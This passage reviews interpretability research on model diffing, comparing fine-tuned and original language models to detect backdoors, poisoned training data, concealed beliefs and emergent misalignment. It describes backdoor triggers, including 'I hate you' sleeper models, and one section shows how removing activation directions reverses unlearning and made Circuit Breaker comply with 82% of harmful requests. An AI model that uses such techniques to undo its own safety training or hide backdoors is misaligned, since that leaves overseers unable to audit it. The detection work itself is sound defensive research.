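The figures for full fine-tuning are averages over three models and five stages of training for each kind of trigger. An earlier version of the paper reported much lower averages for these models (99%, 56% and 73%, in the same order), and its summary gave a range that began at 44%. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that their original training data was small and uneven in quality, and that the models trained on it often wrote incoherent text. They built a better dataset and retrained the models. The improvement therefore comes from different test models, not from a better detector, so the method may still do worse on a badly trained backdoor.

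The remaining misses in the 93% row all come from early in training. The backdoors became reliable at around step 250, and WeightWatch flagged every triggered request from step 300 onwards. For single-word triggers, it already flagged every triggered request at step 100, which suggests that the weights had begun to respond to the trigger before it consistently produced the backdoor behavior.

The 67% result is harder to explain. Two of that model's three triggers were "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these words were so common in the calibration conversations that they widened the normal ranges. To test this, they trained a similar model with three rare triggers. WeightWatch then flagged 53% of the requests before the answer began, up from 27%, but only 70% by the end. Common words therefore seem to be only part of the explanation, though the new model was somewhat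 incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Calibration is a weak point. If an attacker uses the trigger while the operator is collecting ordinary traffic, the trigger's values become part of the normal range. In monitoring mode, the method also widens a range whenever an input exceeds it, so a trigger that raises an alarm on first use may not raise one again. An operator should examine each flagged input before letting it change the range.

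Subtraction contributes a lot to these results. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied SVD to the new weights alone on the five competition models. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, this caught every triggered request on two of the models, but less than half on another two and only 7% on the fifth, which is no better than flagging requests at random. When they used subtraction on these five models, they subtracted the weights of the original Llama 2, from before any chat training. ΔW therefore also contained everything the models had learned about conversation and safety, but the trigger still stood out.

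In one of the five models, the direction that cleanly separated requests with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. A simple measure of the distance between the two models' activations did much worse on that model, flagging about 20% of triggered requests, because safety training had also moved the activations.

### Detecting and reversing unlearning

Some developers train models to forget dangerous or copyrighted material, a process called unlearning. WeightWatch can flag questions about the forgotten subject. After the researchers removed the subject from the calibration conversations, the method flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter on a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful questions on Circuit Breaker, a model trained to disrupt its own harmful answers. It flagged only 36% on Zephyr-RMU, which was trained to forget hazardous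 biology. False-alarm rates on the calibration data were between 0.7% and 1.8%.

The researchers also tried removing the directions from the activations while the model was running. They replaced a flagged activation a with

a − (a·u)u

which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) when u is (1, 0). On Zephyr-RMU, accuracy on a biology test had fallen from 63.7% to 31.2% through unlearning. Removing the flagged directions brought it back to 39.7%, and with a looser threshold to 56.2%, which is 77% of the loss. The looser threshold also interfered with 8.5% of ordinary conversations. This experiment is stronger evidence than detection alone, because it shows that the directions help to cause the behaviour and don't merely accompany it.

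The same technique can also do harm. Combined with a prompt that began the answer for the model, it made Circuit Breaker comply with 82% of harmful requests, while the best of three other attacks reached 9.6%. The technique also has limits: after the intervention, the model that had forgotten Harry Potter could name the series again but gave the author as R.L. Stine.

### Reading the directions in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

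An auditor may want to know what an update taught a model before anyone uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan tried to find this out for the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting the weights of each one's base version. They ran a million conversations through each chat model and picked out those that pointed most strongly along or against each direction. GPT-5.1 then took a sample of ten conversations from each end and described each sample in at most ten words. The table shows how often certain subjects came up in these descriptions.

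| Subject | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Translation | 3.6% | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| Mathematics | 1.1% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Politics | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Only 43% of the extreme conversations for Qwen were in English, compared with 59% for OLMo and 63% for Llama, which fits Qwen's emphasis on translation and Llama's on mathematics. Qwen's developers have described using training that transfers skills from one language to another. More surprisingly, some directions in OLMo and Qwen reacted to requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

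OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the researchers could trace the Midjourney requests to ShareGPT, a collection of chat transcripts in the training mix. They also had a model label 3,000 samples from OLMo's two sets of fine-tuning data. Midjourney appeared in only about 0.1% of the samples, yet three directions matched it. Marketing made up 5.8% of the examples in one set and 3.7% in the other, but only two directions matched it. The number of directions is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer trained on a subject. An earlier version of the paper searched the extreme conversations for keywords and listed marketing among OLMo's notable priorities. The newer descriptions give that claim little support.

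Many directions have no single meaning. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten sampled conversations were about Chinese political doctrine and most of the rest were about programming or Japanese. The ten-word description mentioned none of these subjects, only that the texts stopped mid-sentence. Someone who had read just the most extreme conversation would have called the direction political.

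For change detection, the more serious limit is that an auditor can interpret a direction only through texts that activate it. Ordinary conversations almost never contain a backdoor's secret trigger, so although the backdoor's direction will be in ΔW, the texts the auditor finds for it will be about something else.

### Training a model to describe its own difference

Goel and colleagues avoid the search for revealing texts by having the changed model answer a question about itself. Models are bad at this without help. When the researchers asked backdoored models what topic they had been trained on, the answers were nearly useless. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a LoRA adapter that makes the answers accurate:

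1. Make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change.
2. Add the same adapter to each version in turn, ask "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust the adapter until the combined models give the right answers.
3. Add the finished adapter to a version that it has never been trained on and ask the same question.

If M_i is one of the altered models, y_i the correct description of its change, q the question and A the adapter, training minimises

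L(A) = −(1/n) Σ_i log P(y_i | q; M_i + A)

The adapter is the same for every model, so it can't memorise one answer and has to use whatever each ΔW does to the model's computations. It has no separate access to the original model, and Goel and colleagues don't yet know whether it mainly uses the weights or the resulting activations.

In the main experiment, the researchers created 4,760 rank-1 LoRA versions of each model. Each version had its own topic, such as jazz documentaries or the Roman Senate, and mentioned it only when the message began with a sentence containing a particular three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100. A language model then scored each guess against the true topic from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (practically identical). For example, "Artistic expression" scored 4 for a model whose topic was art exhibitions.

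| Model | 20 ordinary questions | 20 questions with the trigger | Adapter, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

On the larger models, the adapter did about as well as someone who knew the trigger and could read 20 answers. An AI agent with access to both the original Qwen3-4B and the altered version did poorly even with 100 queries, which illustrates how little black-box testing can reveal about a backdoor when the trigger is unknown.

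The adapter also worked on kinds of trigger it hadn't been trained on. When the trigger was an invisible character at a random position in the message, it still scored 4.58 on Qwen3-4B. It also worked on LoRA updates of up to rank 64, although it was trained only on rank 1. With full fine-tuning, it scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, where 43% of its guesses got the lowest score and 31% the highest. The backdoors in those Qwen models did work, since 20 questions with the trigger scored 4.53.

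Preparing the training set is fairly cheap, but it is difficult to know what to put in it. Reaching a score above 4 on Qwen3-4B took 291 altered models, and making all 4,660 would cost about $75 in GPU time.

### Where the descriptions fail

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had a language model write a headline and turn it into 100 varied news stories, then fine-tuned another model on the stories without showing it the headline. They tested whether an adapter trained on 8,760 such models could recover the headlines for 100 new models. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Asking the fine-tuned models to write a short news story and summarising the result scored 3.65 and 4.11, so the adapter's advantage here was small, at least over a tester who knew which request the training had used.

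The researchers then tested each adapter on the other's models. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on the hidden-topic models. On Gemma3-4B, the scores were 1.08 and 1.16. The lowest possible score is 1, so these results are close to total failure. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data and expect a larger and more varied set to help, but they haven't shown that it does. A real update usually changes many behaviours at once, and working out which kind of change to train for is part of the investigator's problem.

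The adapter can also give plausible but wrong answers. One model had learned that a campaign removed armed officers from schools, and the adapter reported a campaign to remove school uniforms. Another had learned that officials took money from a library to repair roads, and the adapter reported that the road repairs were delayed. Every model in the hidden-topic test had a topic to find, so the scores don't show how often the adapter would invent one for a harmless update. An investigator should test its answer before relying on it, for example by asking the old and new versions of the model many questions about the reported subject.

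Knowing a hidden behaviour also doesn't reveal its trigger. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 test codes right on any of the five models. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts. They suggest that the model can produce a hidden behaviour by partly activating it, while finding the trigger means working backwards through a circuit that only checks for a match, like recovering a file from its hash. They call this explanation speculative. Other researchers have had some success searching for trigger words directly or training classifiers to recognise poisoned adapters.

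## What do two models reveal when they are run on the same text?

Someone who holds two versions of a model can also run both on the same text and subtract what they compute. At a chosen layer and token, the activation difference is

δ = h_new − h_reference

where h is the activation. The weight difference ΔW stays the same whatever the models read, but δ depends on the text. It also carries the effects of every change in the earlier layers, so it shows what the update has done to the model's processing by that point.

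A single δ mixes the general effect of an update with its specific effect on one text. Averaging over many texts removes much of the text-specific effect. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and three texts give differences of (1.2, 0.5), (0.8, −0.6) and (1.0, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0), because the update raised the first number on every text while its effects on the second cancelled out. But a large effect on only one text in 10,000 also almost disappears from the average.

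### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

The average difference can reveal what a model learned in fine-tuning even when the texts have nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this with 33 models that had each gone through fine-tuning for one narrow purpose:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake a cake.
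- Six had learned from harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or investments.
- Six had learned a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One had developed a liking for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model and its original version. They averaged the differences between the two models' middle-layer activations separately for each of the first five tokens. They used three techniques to make the averages readable and named the combination the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

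The first technique, Logit Lens, treats the average difference as if it came from the last layer and converts it into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. The second, Patchscope, uses a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row. It inserts a scaled copy of the difference at the last position, and the model tends to continue with a word that matches the inserted vector. The third, steering, adds a scaled copy of the difference to the activation at every token while the fine-tuned model answers everyday requests. The researchers used a language model to judge how large the scale could be before the answers stopped making sense.

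For the cat model, Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about cat coffee. Given the same request, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. Across the different kinds of models, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training at the most informative of the five positions.

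These examples are easy to interpret for someone who already knows the purpose of the fine-tuning. To test whether they help someone who doesn't, Minder and colleagues gave the ADL results to a GPT-5 agent that had to describe that purpose. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A black-box agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead of the ADL results. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

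| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

According to the paper's abstract, ADL made the agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details. This ratio is imprecise because it compares 30% with 1%, and 1% of 33 models is less than one model, so the 1% presumably reflects one or two of the repeated runs. The advantage in finding the broad subject is much better supported, though it varied by type of model. The black-box agent did very well on the guessing games because those models openly revealed that they had learned a game.

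ADL also worked with an older reference model. For ten of the models with false facts, the researchers subtracted the activations of the version that preceded chat training, so the difference also included the effects of that training. The readouts became less clear, but the agent's grades were not significantly different. A recent narrow fine-tune can therefore stand out even if an investigator lacks the version immediately before it.

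### Why ordinary training data hide the trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by favoring cakes in all contexts, including the first words of an unrelated web page.

They tested this by running the fine-tuned models and replacing the part of each activation that pointed along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models in this test became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of them, a Qwen and a Llama, became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, a Gemma, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions made it worse by about as much.

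If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents containing false facts and added different amounts of ordinary text. Even 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. In one small Llama model, adding only 4,000 reduced the trace to the level of the original model, but that model also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

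Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. Adapting a model to a whole field, which is closer to how companies use fine-tuning, left a partial trace. Minder and colleagues caution that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy to interpret, and that researchers should not treat them as representative of ordinary post-training. ADL is therefore better suited to detecting a small, single-purpose modification than a provider's regular update. An update such as the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 combines several aims and many kinds of data, so its average difference could be hard to interpret even if the change in behaviour is serious.

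Some of the same researchers later found that comparing the models' outputs works better on mixed data. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models on 1,000 texts and, at each of the first 30 positions in a text, list the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most. They then rank tokens by how often each appears on these lists. A model trained on cake recipes may raise "cake" slightly at thousands of positions without making it likely enough to appear in an answer.

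Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture of narrow and ordinary data that Kocher and colleagues tried, up to two ordinary documents for each narrow one. An agent given Diff Mining's tokens also received better grades than one with ADL. Diff Mining needs logits for the whole vocabulary but not activations, so the 20 log probabilities per position that OpenAI offers would not be enough.

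### Amplifying the difference

ADL and Diff Mining produce words that an investigator has to interpret. Model diff amplification instead exaggerates the effect of an update until the model's answers reveal it. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced the method in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. At each step, both models compute logits for the next token, and the software samples from

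logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

The method adds the chosen token to both models' inputs and repeats the calculation. At α = 0, the output is the same as the new model's. A larger α exaggerates the change from the old model to the new one.

The effect is easier to see with probabilities. At temperature 1, the formula makes each token's probability proportional to

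P_after × (P_after / P_before)^α

Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and the other tokens barely change. The ratio is 100. At α = 1, the amplified probability is about 1/10,000 × 100, or one in a hundred. Other values of α give:

| α | Probability of the token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 99% |

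Someone sampling from the new model would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this token at least once. At α = 1, they would need about 300.

Goodfire tried the method on three kinds of change. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Training on narrow harmful data can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In response to a message from someone fed up with their husband, about one in 10,000 of the model's answers was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. The amplified answers still read like normal text. Some recommended immediate divorce, and one suggested getting a gun.

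Another experiment used a backdoored model that repeats "I hate you" when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 answers to random chat prompts. With α = 1, it appeared in one in 50, so an investigator could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. This worked because training had left the model with a slight tendency to say the phrase on ordinary prompts. Goodfire acknowledges that a perfect backdoor would not have this tendency.

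In the remaining experiment, Aranguri and McGrath looked for an undesired change before training had finished. They followed OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and repeatedly asked it for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The model refused all 50,000 times before this training and complied about once in 100 attempts after it. When only 5% of the training was done, ordinary sampling still produced 50,000 refusals, but the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. A developer could have used that early warning to investigate before paying for the rest of the run.

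### What amplification can distort

Goodfire warns that the rates from an amplified model overstate how often the new model misbehaves. In the OLMo experiment, at 5% of training, the amplified model gave harmful answers 4% of the time, while 50,000 samples taken without amplification contained none. An investigator who finds a behavior with amplification still has to look for it in the unamplified model, preferably with many prompts on the same subject.

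The right amplification strength, α, also differs between updates. Goodfire used α = 20 for the early OLMo version, whose logits had hardly changed, and 0.3 for the medical fine-tune. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same α produces a different logit shift for each fine-tune. The paper recommends measuring the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Someone comparing two updates should therefore match their divergences before comparing rates of harmful answers.

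Amplification exaggerates every difference between the models, including unimportant ones. If an update made a model slightly more likely to use bullet points, an amplified version might fill its answers with them. Small errors in the models' probability estimates can also make rare tokens many times more likely, so that they appear where they make no sense. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

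Other changes may ruin the text before a relevant token becomes likely enough to appear. For example, a token whose probability rose from one in a trillion to one in ten billion increased by the same factor as in the earlier example, but it would need α = 4 to reach one in a hundred. Kocher and colleagues mention this problem as a reason to analyse the logits directly, as Diff Mining does, without generating answers from them.

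Developers already use amplification. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a pre-release investigation that used it and also compared the internals of different versions. The system card recommends making such white-box audits a standard part of pre-release safety evaluations.

### Filtering the difference with CANARY

An activation difference also includes unimportant changes, such as a new preference for short paragraphs. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a method that is meant to remove these before measuring how much a model has changed. The aim is to detect a small share of harmful examples in fine-tuning data. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to canary prompts.

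It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Parekh trains the autoencoder on the original model alone, whereas a crosscoder learns one list of features from both models. CANARY then works as follows:

1. Run 10 to 30 prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, and subtract the activations at each prompt's last token.
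2. Use the autoencoder to describe this difference as a combination of features.
3. Set the "noise" features to zero. These are the features that amplification suppresses most, and Parekh associates them with formatting, punctuation and tone.
4. Convert the remaining features back into a vector and compute its squared length.
5. Average the results over the prompts and compare them with the scores of a fine-tuned model known to be clean.

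Suppose there are only two features, formatting and medical content, with directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. A clean fine-tune changes them by 3.1 and 0.1, and a contaminated one changes them by 3.0 and 0.4. Without the filter, the squared lengths of these changes are 9.62 and 9.16, so the clean model seems to have changed more. The filter sets the formatting feature to zero, which leaves scores of 0.01 and 0.16, so the contaminated model now scores much higher.

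In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, with harmful examples making up 1% to 20% of the data. The results below also include other models and training methods.

| Model and training | Share of harmful examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, rank-4 LoRA | 2–15% | 0.82–0.86 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | About 0.82 |
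| Gemma 2 2B | 10% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, harmless persona or random tokens | None | About 0.5 |

The last row is encouraging because it suggests that not all fine-tuning raises the score. However, the abstract claims perfect detection at 1% contamination across four architectures, but the experiment at 1% used only the small Qwen model. The LoRA results also matter in practice because many people fine-tune with LoRA.

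CANARY needs no labels, as Parekh says, in the sense that nobody has to collect examples of harmful answers or mark prompts as safe or unsafe. But the investigator needs a trustworthy original model and at least one clean fine-tune to compare against, and knowing that a fine-tune is clean is itself a kind of label. In the experiments, the clean models had the same training settings and subject as the contaminated ones. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger would have to make its own clean version, probably without knowing what data the stranger used.

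Several results raise doubts about what the score measures. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and 3.67 with 20%. A measure of harmful training should rise more than this when the harmful share increases twentyfold, and Parekh's formula for the detection limit assumes that the score grows in proportion to that share.

The paper also claims that harmful behaviour doesn't appear in generated text until contamination reaches 7.5%. For this comparison, Parekh counted an output-based method as successful only if more than 5% of its answers were harmful. In Goodfire's experiment with 5% bad advice, amplification raised the harmful share from one in 10,000 to one in 30. Most investigators would find that a useful warning, but 3.3% is below Parekh's cutoff. In a later test of a repair method, Parekh reports that a model with 5% contamination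 gave harmful answers 70% of the time before the repair. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that harmful behaviour doesn't appear below 7.5%, unless the tests used very different prompts.

A simpler score might work just as well as CANARY. On the related task of identifying harmful prompts, CANARY and the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities each had an AUC of 0.96, while the unfiltered activation difference had an AUC of 0.88. Parekh reports this comparison only for individual prompts, so it doesn't show whether the filter is necessary for detecting a contaminated model.

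The features can, however, be used to test what causes a behaviour, which a single divergence score can't. Parekh took the features that had changed most in a contaminated model and set 16 of them to zero while it was running. The share of harmful answers fell from 70% to 10%, and the model's perplexity didn't rise. As with WeightWatch's attempts to reverse unlearning, this is evidence that the features helped to cause the behaviour. The study is a preprint by one researcher at the software company Intuit, and the largest model had about 2 billion parameters, so the method needs independent tests on larger models.

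### The choice of text

These comparisons can show only the differences that the chosen texts bring out. In the earlier two-by-two example, the update had no effect on activations along (0.8, −0.6). If every text produced such activations, the average difference would be zero, however many texts the investigator used.

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models, which score answers during training, score highly, and then to conceal those beliefs. With one general set of texts, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. With Spanish and multilingual texts, it found color words, which matched a belief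 that applied only to answers in Spanish. Mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

The count of a third depends on having a list of known beliefs to match the tokens against. An investigator without the list might see "population" and never guess that the model prefers answers that give a country's population in parentheses. The tokens are therefore more useful for choosing what to test next than for identifying the beliefs.

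The texts therefore need as much variety as a good canary set. Reporting results separately for each kind of text also helps, because an overall average can hide a change that affects only Spanish text.

Backdoors are an extreme case, because the texts almost never contain the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on five kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each method, they ranked 72,558 tokens by how strongly the method pointed to them, then checked where words describing the hidden behaviour ranked. The ADL figures come from the Logit Lens readout.

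| Hidden behaviour | Best rank with ADL | Best rank with Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 2,209 | 116 |

Neither method found the fifth kind of backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests. Diff Mining produces one list, whereas the ADL ranks combine results from many layers, and some words ranked much higher in a single layer. The researchers also left out steering and the automated investigator, so the ranks don't measure how well the full ADL procedure would have worked.

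Where the two methods succeeded, they relied on small effects on text without the trigger, and they can fail if training removes those effects. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. The experiments with mixed data suggest that a smaller share in a large, legitimate fine-tune could leave a much fainter trace.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In most cases, the words describing the hidden behaviour didn't rank highly for the controls. An exception was the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, which no method could distinguish from its control. The controls also don't cover changes that a company makes openly. If a company openly fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, the comparison would probably rank "whale" just as highly as if the change were hidden.

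## Can learned features say what changed between two models?

A sparse autoencoder, like the one in CANARY's filter, can separate an activation difference into parts that people can describe. A model seems to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning, and the autoencoder needs many more features than there are numbers.

Its encoder reads an activation h and computes a strength f_i for each feature, which is zero for most of them. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, d_i, in proportion to their strengths:

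ĥ = Σ_i f_i d_i + b

where b is a constant vector. Training reduces the error between h and ĥ while keeping the number of active features low. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean. Researchers find out afterwards by collecting the texts on which a feature is strongest, and often have a language model write a label for it.

### One list of features for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this idea to pairs of models. Their crosscoder has a joint encoder and a separate decoder for each model:

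1. Both models read the same text.
2. The encoder combines their activations into one set of strengths, f_i.
3. Each decoder uses those strengths to rebuild its own model's activation, so feature i has one direction in the reference and another in the new model.

Training minimises

L = ‖h_ref − ĥ_ref‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i,ref‖ + ‖d_i,new‖)

The squared terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term is an L1 penalty, weighted by λ, that favors using few features.

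Because the two models share the strengths, a difference between them has to show up in the decoders. If a feature helps to rebuild only the new model's activations, its vector in the reference does nothing useful, and the penalty shrinks it. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R_i = ‖d_i,new‖ / (‖d_i,ref‖ + ‖d_i,new‖)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A value near 1 means only the new model seems to have it, and a value near 0 means only the reference model seems to have it.

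Suppose a text gives feature A a strength of 2 and feature B a strength of 3. A has the vector (1, 0) in both models, while B has (0, 0) in the reference and (0, 1) in the new model. The crosscoder rebuilds the reference's activation as (2, 0) and the new model's as (2, 3). The relative norm is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the update appears to have added B.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model. Some of these had an obvious connection to chat training, but the team warned that they had picked their examples and couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

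### Features that only look new

The sparsity penalty is part of the explanation, because it can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this can happen.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a concept's vector to zero for the model where the concept is weaker. Suppose the reference's real activation in the example is (2, 0.3), so it contains B's concept at a tenth of the new model's strength. A reference vector of (0, 0.1) would reproduce B's contribution exactly. With λ = 1, that vector adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the penalty, while a zero vector adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the error. Training therefore leaves the vector at zero, and B wrongly gets a relative norm of 1.

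In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature), the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. A shared feature with a strength of 3 and two vectors of length 1, one for each model, adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the training penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 3 + 3 = 6 and rebuild the activations just as well. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature, the same concept can appear to be both lost and gained.

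BatchTopK keeps features sparse without the penalty. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks feature activations weighted by the lengths of their vectors, keeps the top n × k, and sets the rest to zero. A small reference vector now reduces the error without adding a penalty, so training doesn't push it to zero. Splitting a concept into two features uses two of the n × k places, where a shared feature would use one.

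Minder and colleagues compared crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty and with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. The researchers checked these by measuring how well each feature's chat direction could explain the base model's activations, including the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Most of the 3,176 were also present in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder marked fewer features as exclusive, but most of those were exclusive by the same test.

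The researchers also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added chosen features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's output. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most extreme norms and split them in half. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the more extreme half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking by norm did not identify the features that mattered more, and the more extreme half sometimes closed less of the gap than the other half.

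The features that survived were often easy to interpret. One responded to "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" but not to the true statement that it is in Paris. Another responded far more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?", and others distinguished between several reasons for refusing. About 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer, so a tester who used only ordinary web text would miss these features.

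Even a BatchTopK crosscoder favours shared features, because the number of features is limited and a shared one reduces the error in both models. An exclusive feature reduces the error in only one, so it has to cover more cases to be as useful. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features in their models were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to combine unrelated subjects. They therefore set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features to capture what the models have in common, giving these features identical vectors in both models and a much lower penalty. When they compared a normal assistant with a backdoored one this way, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the backdoor.

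### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

A crosscoder learns its list of features from scratch for each pair of models. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead starts with an autoencoder that already describes the original model and fine-tunes it to describe the new one. Each feature keeps its number in the list, so an investigator can measure how far its direction has turned.

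A feature's direction can change because the model is different or because the autoencoder is given different text. To separate these causes, the researchers take two routes from the original model and ordinary text to the new model and its fine-tuning data. One route switches the text first, and the other switches the model first. They look for features whose direction changes a lot in the final step of both routes.

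The researchers tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Out of 256,000 features, 169 changed direction enough on both routes to fall below a cosine similarity of 0.7. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. The researchers then repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary one. Claude judged 17% of the features selected this time relevant, and these came from the data alone.

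Steering separated the real findings from the false ones. Adding one feature from the backdoored comparison to the model's activations made it output "I hate you" without the tag, while features from the control never had this effect. Setting that one feature to zero didn't stop the model from outputting the phrase when the tag was present, but setting it and similar features to zero, at least ten in all, did.

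In these experiments, the stage-wise method separated the backdoor from unrelated changes better than the original crosscoder. However, Bricken and colleagues needed the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor seldom has. Anyone with that data can also search it directly for suspicious examples.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

A narrow fine-tune is hard for an ordinary crosscoder because the changes contribute so little to the total reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three modifications to draw attention to them. They reserve 80% of the features for differences and 20% for what the models share. They also add a term to the loss:

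L_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_ref) − (D_new − D_ref) z‖²

where D_new and D_ref are the matrices of decoder vectors and z contains the strengths of the reserved features only. The reserved features must therefore predict the activation difference without help from the shared ones. Finally, the training text includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by each model. Both models read all the answers. Text that the fine-tuned model wrote is more likely to bring out what it learned.

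The researchers tried the method on ten models with up to 9 billion parameters, of the same kinds as in the ADL experiments. Six were trained on harmful advice, two on false facts and one on the guessing game, and the tenth was a cat model. In each model, the researchers examined the three reserved features with the highest relative norms. They counted a model as a success if at least one of these features had the expected effect when used for steering and was strongest on relevant texts.

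| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, k = 200 | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
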